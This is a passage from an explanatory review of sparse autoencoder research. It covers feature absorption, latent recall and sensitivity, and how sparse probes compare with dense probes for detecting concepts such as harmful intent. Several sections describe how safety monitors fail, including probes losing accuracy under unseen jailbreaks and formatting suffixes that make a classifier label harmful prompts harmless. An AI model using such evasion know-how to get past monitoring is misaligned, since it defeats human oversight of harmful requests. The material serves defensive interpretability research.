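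Finally, one can read a sample of a latent's firings and count how many are correct. This measures precision, which stays at 1 in the two-concept model no matter how much the specific latent absorbs. Chanin and colleagues note that much earlier work looked mainly at the strongest examples, and several of the more rigorous studies measured only precision.

### First letters as a test of recall

Chanin and colleagues studied first-letter detection, where a token's spelling determines the correct label. They compared each letter's probe with its closest latent at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using all the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

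The latents' scores varied widely, but no dictionary matched the probes. To check whether they had picked the wrong latents, Chanin and colleagues also selected them by training a sparse probe and taking the latent with the largest weight. The results were nearly identical. For most letters, one or two latents stood out clearly from the others.

L0 largely determined what kind of error the latents made. In dictionaries with a low L0, the first-letter latents had high precision but missed many words that began with their letter. In dictionaries with a high L0, they caught most of those words but also fired on many that began with other letters. A researcher who chose a dictionary by the precision of its latents would therefore tend to choose one whose latents miss many words.

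Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in the later layers. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 differs between letters. Rare letters such as Z had their best F1 at the lowest L0, while other letters had theirs at around 30 to 50. There may be no single L0 that suits every concept in the same dictionary.

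Because precision cannot exceed 1, an F1 score also sets a minimum for recall of F1 / (2 − F1). Latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent, has an F1 of 0.81, so its recall is at least 0.81 / 1.19, or 0.68. It misses 32% of the S words in the test if its precision is perfect, and fewer if it sometimes fires on words that start with other letters.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change which letter the model named by editing latents. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for another letter to its usual level. This often worked in the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, but the averages again hid the fact that the edit had its full effect on some tokens and none on others. Absorption would produce this result, since setting a latent to zero does nothing on a word where it is already silent and a specific latent supplies the letter. The experiment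 did not test that explanation, and the edit could have failed for other reasons.

A low recall figure doesn't distinguish between causes either. A "starts with S" latent may be silent because a specific latent has absorbed the letter, the letter is split between two latents as L was, the activation fell just below the latent's threshold, or the dictionary has no real latent for the letter and the closest one tracks something else.

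### The absorption rate

To separate absorption from the other causes, Chanin and colleagues defined the absorption rate. They first account for splitting by starting from a sparse probe on one latent and adding latents for as long as each new one raises F1 by more than 0.03. They treat the resulting group as the general latents for that letter. They then collect the tokens that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which no latent in the group activates.

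For each of these tokens, they estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's ability to name the letter, using a fast approximation to ablation. They count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect passes two tests. Its decoder direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction, and its effect must exceed that of the next latent by at least 1.0. The scale of the effect is the same as in the ablation of "short", which passes both tests easily. The rate is then

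absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens that the probe classifies correctly

If a letter has more than 200 missed tokens, only a random sample of 200 is tested. The absorption rate's denominator includes all tokens that the probe gets right, so the rate is normally much lower than the share of tokens missed. In an invented example, the probe correctly identifies 1,000 tokens as starting with S, and the general latents do not activate on 280 of them. If 30 tokens in a sample of 200 pass both tests, about 42 of the 280 are absorbed. The absorption rate is then 4.2%, while the latents miss 28% of the tokens, and the other 238 misses remain unexplained.

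Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, and report that the results are not sensitive to them. Any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work about as well as 1.0. The cosine test mainly saves computation by ruling out latents that are clearly unrelated to the letter.

Chanin and colleagues call the rate a conservative estimate because it excludes partial absorption, described earlier, and cases in which two or more latents share the absorbed direction, since no single latent then has a clear lead. The rate also cannot be used in later layers. By about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the model has already copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating a latent at the word no longer has any effect. They therefore report rates only for layers 0 to 17, though they expect absorption to continue in later layers.

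The rate is less strict than the analysis of "short" in one respect, because it skips the step of removing the probe's direction from the specific latent. Ablating a latent for a whole word could therefore disturb the model's answer by removing the word's identity, even if the latent does not carry the letter. The cosine test protects only weakly against this. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.02, so an unrelated latent would exceed 0.025 more than one time in ten. Most of the absorbing latents had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15, well above 0.025, so the problem is probably small. Still, the rate may count a few tokens that are not absorbed, as well as leaving out many that are.

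Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, with no obvious trend across layers. The affected letters varied a great deal between dictionaries. They also found absorption in dictionaries they trained on the first eight layers of two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, some with an L1 penalty and some with TopK. The link with width makes sense because a wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, each of which can absorb a general concept. The link with sparsity fits the proof, where the sparsity penalty is the only reason for absorption.

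Zhang and colleagues applied the probe criterion to another set of dictionaries and also found that absorption, averaged over the 26 letters, increased with width and sparsity. ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50 were an important exception. In these dictionaries, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of its tokens, and no other latent absorbed the tokens they missed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these dictionaries had no latent that represented the letter.

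So a recall of 0.3 in a very sparse dictionary can result from a failure to learn the concept, with no absorption involved. In the Gemma Scope results, recall was lower and absorption was higher at low L0, but these two trends could have partly different causes. The Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU, so the exception that Zhang and colleagues found may not apply to them directly.

The evidence from trained language models is also narrow. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the test in which Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction supports absorption for one latent in one dictionary, and that their tests on trained models cover only first-letter spelling. First letters form an unusually clean hierarchy, in which every word has a fixed parent letter and there are thousands of words. Nobody knows whether the rate would be higher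 or lower for "deception" or "harmful request", because there is no comparable rule for labeling examples of those concepts.

Different papers can also use the same name for different things. *HiPACE* (2026), which measures absorption in controlled settings, distinguishes three meanings: whether the dictionary contains any latent aligned with the parent, whether the specific latent fires on a particular input, and whether a latent fires on all members of a concept or skips some. The absorption rate concerns the third. A dictionary can contain a parent-aligned latent and still have a high absorption rate. Latent 6510, for example, points clearly in the "starts with S" direction but skips "short". Only the skipping matters directly to someone who takes a latent not firing to mean the concept is absent.

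### Testing latents on texts that resemble their own examples

For most latents, no rule as simple as spelling determines whether a text contains the concept, so Tian and colleagues measured recall without naming a concept. They tested how often a latent fires on new texts that closely resemble the texts that activate it, and called this rate the latent's sensitivity.

For each latent, the sensitivity test used 15 short passages on which the latent fired. Ten were the strongest examples, and five came from across the activation range, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. Each passage included the ten tokens before and after the one that activated the latent. GPT-4.1-mini was given these passages, with the activating tokens marked, and asked to write ten new ones that kept whatever the examples had in common and varied only in the ways the examples varied. The latent's sensitivity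 is the share of the new passages that activate it.

The prompt did not include the latent's label. If a latent does not activate on a text that fits its label, either the latent or the label could be at fault, and leaving out the label removes this ambiguity. In early trials, adding the labels made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues thought this was because some labels were too general, which is consistent with the "Tom" example above.

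Their main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents and an L0 of 107, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their own examples after those were cut to short passages.

Most of the 2,061 latents had high sensitivity, but some scored zero. An automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 would probably have led a researcher to consider a latent clear and trustworthy, and 1,347 latents met that threshold. Of these, 82 (6.1%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (1.7%) at 0.2 or less. Each sensitivity score rests on only ten passages, but chance is unlikely to account for these numbers. If the passages were independent, a latent that fires on 90% of such texts would score 0.5 or less about 0.16% of the time, which would produce about two of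 the 82.

Sensitivity had a correlation of 0.24 with the interpretability score, and almost none with how often the latent fired (−0.06) or how similar its decoder direction was to its nearest neighbour's (0.06). None of these common statistics would therefore identify most insensitive latents.

A latent could also score badly because the language model wrote poor imitations. Tian and colleagues checked this with a blinded comparison on 102 passages, all for latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Annotators saw several real examples for a latent and one more passage, which was either another real example (24 cases), a passage written for a different latent (16 cases), or a generated passage that had failed to activate the latent (62 cases). They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of the additional real examples.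 They rated only one of the 62 failed passages as unrelated, and all 16 passages written for other latents as unrelated or weakly related. At least one annotator was also an author, but the blinding makes this less of a concern.

The check is convincing for most of the failures but not for every latent. Eight latents had high interpretability scores but zero sensitivity. Tian and colleagues suspect that three of these results are artefacts, because the generated passages began with the words that should have activated the latent. A model's activations depend on the preceding text, and failures were more common when there was little of it. About 30% of all generated passages had five or fewer tokens before the target.

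Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. Across 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries, it was between 0.92 and 0.94 at a width of 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 at a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents fired. It also appeared on two language models in all seven dictionary designs in SAEBench's collection, including the Matryoshka design, which its inventors intended for scaling to larger widths. At a fixed width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had more sensitive latents. The absorption rate also gets worse with greater width and lower L0.

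The filtering makes these averages hard to apply to a whole dictionary. It removed 51% of the latents that Tian and colleagues examined at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. Some latents are removed only because the texts were cut short, since a latent that depends on a long context will fail on a short passage even if it is reliable. But the filter may also remove latents that are erratic. On the SAEBench dictionaries, it excluded about 36% of the latents and raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The true sensitivity in ordinary use could lie anywhere between those two values. The filter also excludes rare latents, which a monitor for rare and dangerous behaviour would be most likely to use.

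Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity with a clear cause, but they don't attribute any share of the misses to it. They did not look for a specific latent that fired in place of the silent one. Absorption would be expected to produce the decline with width, but other causes could too. For example, latents in a very wide dictionary may respond to narrow combinations of word and context that neither a language model nor a human annotator can work out from 15 examples.

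The method may also overlook absorption. The generated passages imitate texts on which the latent fired, and an absorbed child is missing from those texts. Given 15 examples of words that begin with S, the language model would write more such words, but it would write "short" only by chance. Given 15 examples about dogs other than labradors, it might well leave labradors out, since it is prompted not to be more diverse than the examples. A latent like 6510 could therefore get a high sensitivity score even though it never fires on its absorbed words. The score measures how consistently a latent fires on the kind of input it is known to fire on, whereas the absorption rate concerns the inputs that its examples leave out.

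### When the true concepts are known

Both studies use a proxy for ground truth, such as a probe or a language model's imitations. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this by generating the activations from a list of concepts, so it records exactly which ones are present in each input.

Its standard model has 16,384 concepts, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some are common but most are rare, and on average 34 are present at a time. About two thirds of the concepts (10,880) belong to 128 trees in which a child can appear only when its parent does. Only one child of a parent can be present at a time, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. A child tends to be stronger when its parent is strong. The benchmark also adds weak random correlations across all the concepts.

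David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who built it, trained sparse autoencoders of five designs with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these inputs, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They matched each latent to the concept whose direction was closest to its decoder direction, then scored it as a classifier for that concept, counting any activation above zero as a detection.

The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of only about 0.88. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, as in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Linear probes trained on the same activations did much better, as the table shows. The probe figures are averages over the 4,096 most common concepts.

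| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| Best dictionary design | rises as L0 falls | rises with L0 | about 0.88 |

The comparison slightly favours the probes, because each probe had labelled data and a threshold tuned for the best F1, while the latents had to use a threshold of zero. The two averages also may not cover the same concepts. Still, the probes show that nearly all the information was present in linear form, and the benchmark built the concepts as linear directions. The latents' misses therefore can't be blamed on the concepts not being represented as directions, as they always could be on a real language model.

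The cause of the misses is less clear. The benchmark includes hierarchy, so absorption can occur, but there are at least three other sources of error. The dictionaries have one latent for every four concepts, which encourages latents to mix related concepts (the feature hedging described earlier). The concept directions overlap, so a weak concept can be hard to tell from the combined noise of others. The average input contains 34 concepts, so a dictionary with an L0 of 15 cannot fire a separate latent for each.

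Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied some of these factors one at a time. Stronger correlations lowered F1 slightly. Making the strength of each concept vary more lowered F1 for every design, which they attribute to the difficulty of telling a weak concept from noise. So misses can increase a good deal without any change in the hierarchy. With much deeper trees, Matryoshka dictionaries again had the best F1. These experiments show which conditions make detection harder, but not what share of the misses each cause accounts for.

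The benchmark's data could be used to separate misses due to absorption from other misses, because they show, for every missed input, whether a child of the concept was present and which latents fired instead. But the published scores are averages over all latents and don't separately count misses on inputs where a child was present, so the share due to absorption is unknown even in the one setting where every concept is known.

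## What the misses do to sparse probing

When a specific latent fires in place of a general one, the dictionary still represents the concept, so a classifier that reads several latents can catch cases that the general latent misses. Such a classifier is a k-sparse probe, where k is the number of latents it may use. The detector discussed so far, a single latent with a threshold, is the case k = 1. Researchers have compared k-sparse probes with dense linear probes on more than a hundred tasks, and the dense probes usually perform better. Absorption is one possible reason, but the experiments don't rule out several others.

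### Choosing the latents and fitting the classifier

A k-sparse probe needs texts labelled as containing the concept (positives) or not (negatives). Each latent has an activation at every token, so the researcher reduces each latent's activations on a text to one number. In its main experiments, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* uses the activation at the last token. Other studies take the largest activation in the text (max-pooling) or the average.

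The next step is to choose k latents out of thousands or millions. The most common rule ranks them by mean difference:

score of latent i = | average activation on positives − average activation on negatives |

The probe keeps the k latents with the highest scores. Another selection rule uses L1 regression, which fits a classifier to all latents at once with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. A larger penalty pushes more weights to exactly zero. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used both rules in a 2025 study of harmful prompts. For L1 regression, they varied the penalty until about k latents remained, then fitted a new classifier to those latents without the penalty. The two rules generally gave similar results.

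*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks latents by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a latent fired reveals about the label. It repeats the ranking inside every round of cross-validation, so the examples used to tune the classifier don't influence the choice of latents. This matters because some of the many candidates will separate a small training set by luck.

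Finally, the researcher fits a logistic regression, as for a dense probe but with only the k chosen latents as inputs.

Most of these studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

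### How recall grows with k

Suppose a general latent for harmful requests misses 40% of them because 20 specific latents, such as one for forged documents and one for stolen cars, fire instead. Each specific latent fires on 2% of harmful requests. No text activates more than one of the 21 latents, and none of them fires on harmless text. The probe flags a text whenever one of its latents fires, which logistic regression can achieve by giving each of them a large positive weight.

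With k = 1, the probe uses only the general latent, so its recall is 0.60 by the 1 − c rule. Each specific latent added after that raises recall by 0.02.

| k | Latents used | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General latent | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | General latent and 4 specific ones | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 20 | General latent and 19 specific ones | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At k = 21 the probe catches every case. When it misses positives, its AUROC is higher than its recall, because a missed positive has the same score as every negative and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. At an AUROC of 0.80, the probe misses two in five harmful requests. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also flag every harmless request.

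The table shows the best case, because ranking by mean difference might not select the specific latents next. If all latents fire with strength 1, the general latent scores 0.60 and each specific latent scores 0.02. A latent for blunt commands that fires on 30% of the harmful texts and 20% of the harmless ones scores 0.10, so it ranks above all 20 specific latents. Four such latents would fill the remaining places at k = 5 and leave recall near 0.60. A specific latent ranks higher if it fires strongly, as the latent for "short" does. L1 regression fits the latents together, so it can give weight to one that catches what the others miss. But a latent that matters for only 2% of positives improves the fit very little, and a strong penalty will remove it.

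The more serious problem arises when a subtype is missing from the training data. Suppose the training texts include 15 of the 20 subtypes. A probe with the general latent and those 15 specific latents has perfect recall on the training texts and on any test set from the same source. On texts with the original mix of subtypes, it misses 10% of cases. If half of the harmful requests in a new source belong to the five unseen subtypes, the probe misses half of the harmful requests. A larger k does not help, because a latent that never fired in training has a mean difference of exactly zero and the regression has no data for setting its weight.

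This can happen by chance in a small training set. With 50 positives, a given 2% subtype has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of never appearing, so on average about seven of the 20 subtypes would be absent.

A dense probe has an advantage here because an activation vector for an unseen subtype still contains the parent's direction. A probe that has learned this direction will detect it no matter which latent the dictionary uses. But the probe may instead have learned something else that separated the training texts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests linear probes and sparse autoencoders on concept combinations absent from training, and argues that both fail. When a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, a boundary that separates the combinations seen in training can be wrong for new ones.

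### Detecting harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and their team expected sparse probes to do well on unfamiliar data because they thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns than a dense probe, which can use anything in the activations. They tested this on detecting harmful intent in user prompts, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google. A prompt counted as harmful even if the model complied.

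The training prompts combined harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. The team added jailbreaks, texts that attackers use to get a model to comply, to some of the harmful prompts. They also placed some prompts inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text. As a result, some harmful prompts looked innocent, and vice versa.

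The out-of-distribution test used different sources from the training data, including AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and an internal chat dataset. It also modified prompts with two new jailbreaks and with new harmless tasks, such as repeating the prompt in capital letters. The training data had used four other jailbreaks, including a role-play and a string of adversarial characters. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts.

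The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the new, out-of-distribution jailbreaks. The activations therefore contained the information in linear form.

Single latents did much worse than the dense probe and could not even fit the training set. The original dictionaries, from the Gemma Scope collection, had not been trained on real conversations with the model, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data. This improved the best single latent, which came close to the dense probe in some cases, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

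Smith and colleagues found that probes with more latents did better. About 20 latents were enough to fit the training set and generalise to new prompts from the same distribution. From k = 5 upward, the gap to the dense probe had largely closed, though a small one generally remained. Out of distribution, the k-sparse probes were distinctly worse than the dense probe. The team had predicted the opposite for good dictionaries.

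The invented example shows this pattern, where a probe with enough latents seems complete until the mix of cases changes. But other failures would produce the same pattern, and Smith and colleagues list several that they suspect all contribute. Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to express it. It may also depend on the labellers' judgement, though then it would be surprising that the dense probe transferred so well. Or the combination may be simple, but the dictionary learned its parts badly. The dictionary may lack latents for some relevant directions, so the probe has to approximate them with others. Accidental patterns in the training data may also have their own latents, in which case sparsity would not stop a probe from using them.

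Absorption is one way a dictionary could learn the parts badly. The team mentions it among the known flaws of dictionaries but did not check for it as Chanin and colleagues did with "short". The study therefore shows that sparse probes do worse under new jailbreaks but does not explain why.

The team also trained dense probes on the dictionary's reconstructions to see whether the dictionary had discarded information. The table shows how much worse these probes did than a probe on the original activations.

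| Dictionary | Training | Test, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Absorption probably does not explain these losses, because an absorbing latent still adds the parent's direction to the reconstruction, where a probe can detect it. The losses of 0.048 and 0.039 therefore suggest that the dictionaries failed to reconstruct some of the relevant information, which no choice of latents could restore. On prompts from the training distribution, the losses are under 0.003, so a test on familiar data would barely have revealed the problem.

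Some of the fine-tuning experiments also provide evidence about the causes. The team added the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data, and separately reset a share of the latents so that they could learn new concepts. Neither made a significant difference. If the only problem had been a lack of harmful requests in the dictionaries' training data, the added prompts should have helped, but the team warns that the set-up may be too noisy to detect such effects.

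The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionaries, because the latents had helped clean the data. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the two sources fired on question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned these differences too and transferred less well.

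### Results across 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests whether the result holds more widely. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and their co-authors collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They chose latents by mean difference, with k = 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and k = 128 for performance.

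They asked whether sparse probes help someone who already has good alternatives. For each task, they chose whichever of several conventional methods had the best validation score and recorded its test score, then repeated this with sparse probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding sparse probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. They then reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half of the labels. On average, sparse probes brought no improvement under any of these conditions.

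Probes on dictionaries with a higher L0 did better, while width made little difference. Absorption increases with width and decreases with L0, so it could explain the L0 result but not the width result. A higher L0 also improves reconstruction, which would help the probes regardless of absorption. Newer dictionary designs, some of which aim to reduce absorption, showed a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. These results are a weak test of how much absorption matters because they come from familiar data and many latents per probe, where the specific latents can make up for absorbed cases.

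The team tested the probes on unfamiliar data using eight tasks with altered test texts, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The sparse probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on the activations. To find out why, the team took three tasks on which the sparse probes had done poorly and asked a language model to rank each probe's eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data, so latents that correlated with the task by accident were not the main problem.

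On one of these tasks, recognising the phrase "living room" in French texts, the relevant latent itself failed. This is the latent mentioned earlier that does not fire on French. Its AUROC was 0.99 on the English texts and 0.64 on the French ones. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" would mislead anyone who relied on it here, but the failure is not evidence of absorption, because nobody tested whether a latent for French had taken over the general concept or the original latent had only ever represented the English phrase.

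In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels call their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted earlier. They say sparse probes repeatedly looked promising until the team built a stronger baseline.

### What random dictionaries score

A baseline can also test the dictionary itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with part of each one frozen or nearly frozen at random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move only slightly from those values. In a third, the encoder directions were frozen, so training could change the latents' thresholds but not the patterns they responded to. Each dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had about 74,000 latents.

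They then ran the sparse probing tests from SAEBench, which cover topics such as professions, product reviews and programming languages. The table shows accuracy for dictionaries that use an average of 160 latents per token. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Dictionary | Layer 12, k = 1 | Layer 12, k = 5 | Layer 19, k = 1 | Layer 19, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
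| Random decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Random encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

At layer 12, a single latent from the dictionary with a random decoder does almost as well as one from the trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance, and the selection step picks those. They conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores.

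Their summary that the random versions "match" the trained ones is a little strong. In 21 of 30 comparisons with k = 1, the trained dictionary was significantly better, and its lead was larger at layer 19. But the results show that a moderate score at k = 1 is poor evidence that the chosen latent tracks the concept. If the latent scored best among 74,000 candidates only by chance, absorption isn't needed to explain its misses, because it was never a detector for that concept.

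The same paper supports the idea that dictionaries lack latents for many concepts. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 independent concepts, most of them rare, and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents and the correct L0. Three of the four dictionary designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. Absorption could not have caused this, because no concept implied another. Someone who probes for a rare concept may therefore find no latent for it at any k and have to rely on loosely related ones.

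### Classifiers that did better

Some teams have had better results with latents, usually by letting the classifier use many of them. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 Anthropic note by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, describes classifiers trained to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. The team max-pooled the activations over the prompt and applied L1 regression to the latents. They used synthetic training data and dictionaries trained on extra biology text.

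With max-pooling, the latents did as well as or slightly better than the raw activations on the synthetic test sets. The largest gain was on a set with the prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where the AUROC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for activations. But the classifier on raw activations did better on prompts written by people. The team presents these results as preliminary and considers raw activations a strong baseline.

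Their classifiers also show how a probe can miss harmful prompts when the relevant latents may be working normally. One latent fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, and the classifier treated it as a sign of harmlessness because harmless training prompts often contained such instructions. The team added each of three such suffixes to 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier labeled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The classifier on raw activations made the same mistake. Smith and colleagues suspected accidental patterns of this kind in their own probes, and here the latents made it possible to find one.

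Max-pooling can prevent some silent misses, because a latent has to fire only once in a text. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* applied linear classifiers and concept vectors to each token and found that most tokens inside a passage about a concept score no higher than tokens elsewhere. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of tokens within the concept scored above nearly all tokens outside it. But most samples contained at least one token with a very high score, and using only these tokens improved detection. The same approach would help with absorption if a text mentions a concept in several ways. If a general latent misses 40% of mentions independently, it misses every mention in a text with three mentions only 6.4% of the time. However, mentions in one text usually concern the same subtype, and if a specific latent has absorbed that subtype, the general latent doesn't fire on any of them.

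*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also examined the advantage Anthropic had found for max-pooling. On 60 of its tasks, max-pooled sparse probes beat the best last-token method 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for sparse probes without pooling. But the Anthropic comparison max-pooled each dimension of the raw activations, which works poorly because individual dimensions rarely have a meaning. When the team let the baseline learn which tokens to attend to, the sparse probes won only 8.7% of the time.

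The clearest success is a commercial system described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which detects personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to the Japanese company Rakuten's AI agent. For privacy reasons, the team could not train on real messages, so it trained on synthetic ones and tested on real messages in English and Japanese. Recall was the main measure because the purpose was to remove personal data before further processing.

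Probes on latents kept more of their recall on the real messages than probes on raw activations, even those that learned which tokens to attend to. They matched a separate language model that the team had fine-tuned for the task when detections had to have exactly the right boundaries, but did worse than that model when partial overlap was enough. On synthetic English data, probes on raw activations did at least as well as probes on latents. Rakuten deployed the probes on latents. This is the company's account of its own product, but it reports these exceptions and compares the method with several serious alternatives.

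The result is consistent with the weakness of small k, since the final classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can draw on far more than a handful of latents. The classifier also had labels for every token in its training texts, rather than one label per text. The Goodfire team suggests further reasons for the difference from earlier studies, including a larger shift between training and test data and the large share of Japanese text. The team's dictionary was also small, with about 33,000 latents, and the team expects wider dictionaries to split concepts more and generalise worse from small training sets. This would fit with specific latents taking cases away from general ones, but the team did not test it by varying the width.

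### What the comparison measures

Some researchers doubt that sparse probing is a fair test of a dictionary. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the Google DeepMind study that even a perfect dictionary, with a clear latent for every concept in the model, might not give sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. In his view, such experiments test the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which could be false even if the dictionary is excellent.

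A commenter on the post by Kantamneni and Engels gave reasons why even a perfect dictionary could do worse than a dense probe. Kantamneni and Engels used the same layer for every task, and the model may represent some concepts more clearly at other layers. Some concepts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, may not correspond to a direction at any layer. Others may combine too many basic concepts for a small k to express. A dense probe can combine many weak clues in all of these cases. One reply conceded that fixing the layer somewhat favours dense probes, but doubted that it makes much difference.

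These objections are plausible for a concept like harmful intent, but they don't explain the results of *SynthSAEBench*, where linear probes outperformed the latents even though every concept was a direction by construction.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the Google DeepMind study and the study of 113 tasks, replied to Marks that he had changed his view because of other failed applications and problems such as absorption, missing concepts and low sensitivity, as well as the probing results. He would have accepted latents that were slightly worse than probes, but he took the large gap to mean that the dictionaries had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the dictionaries are poor. Both explanations lead to the same misses when the latents are used to detect harmful prompts, so Marks's objection matters more for judging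 whether dictionaries help us understand models than for judging their latents as detectors.

Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use or must ignore. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tried a small, automated version of this by ranking latents by their labels. Absorption makes this approach harder, because someone who chooses latents by their labels would probably discard the absorbing ones, such as latent 1085 for "short".

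## What a silent latent says about whether a concept is absent

Sparse probes need labelled examples. Without them, someone reading a dictionary has only the activations, and may take a latent that stays at zero as a sign that its concept is absent. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" never fires on the transcript of a model's conversation. The reader could conclude that the transcript contains no deception, or that the model did not represent deception while processing it. If the latent also stays silent on many other transcripts, the reader might even conclude that the model has no concept of deception. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

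### Three claims about absence

A text can contain a concept that the model does not represent, as when a small model reads a subtle lie and fails to recognise it. A model can also represent a concept before it appears in the text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which it ended with "rabbit".

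| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The text lacks the concept | The latent fires on nearly all texts of this kind that contain the concept |
| The model does not represent the concept here | Neither the other latents nor the reconstruction error carry the concept, at any relevant token or layer |
| The model has no such concept | The model does not represent the concept on any input, including inputs that call for it |

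Claiming that a concept is absent from a text requires only a latent with good recall. If a latent fired on every deceptive text, its silence would support the claim that a text is not deceptive, even if the model also represented deception in other ways. Claiming that the concept is absent from the activations is harder to support, because they may encode it outside the chosen latent. A dense probe can refute this claim by finding the concept, but a probe that finds nothing is evidence only about linear information at the token and layer where it was applied. Claiming that the concept is absent from the whole model is the strongest claim, and a single input on which the model represents the concept refutes it.

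*Position* (2025), which recommends using dictionaries to discover unknown patterns in data, defines an interpretable latent as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A zero from such a latent would indicate that the concept is absent, but for most latents nobody has checked whether the concept is absent when the latent is zero.

### Why a latent can be silent

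| Cause of silence | Where the concept may be |
|---|---|
| Absorption | In a specific latent, such as the one for "short" |
| Splitting | In other latents that divide the concept between them, such as those for upper-case and lower-case L |
| No latent for the concept | Spread over related latents, or in the reconstruction error |
| Incomplete reconstruction | In the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to rebuild |
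| Wrong label | Anywhere, since this latent tracks something else |
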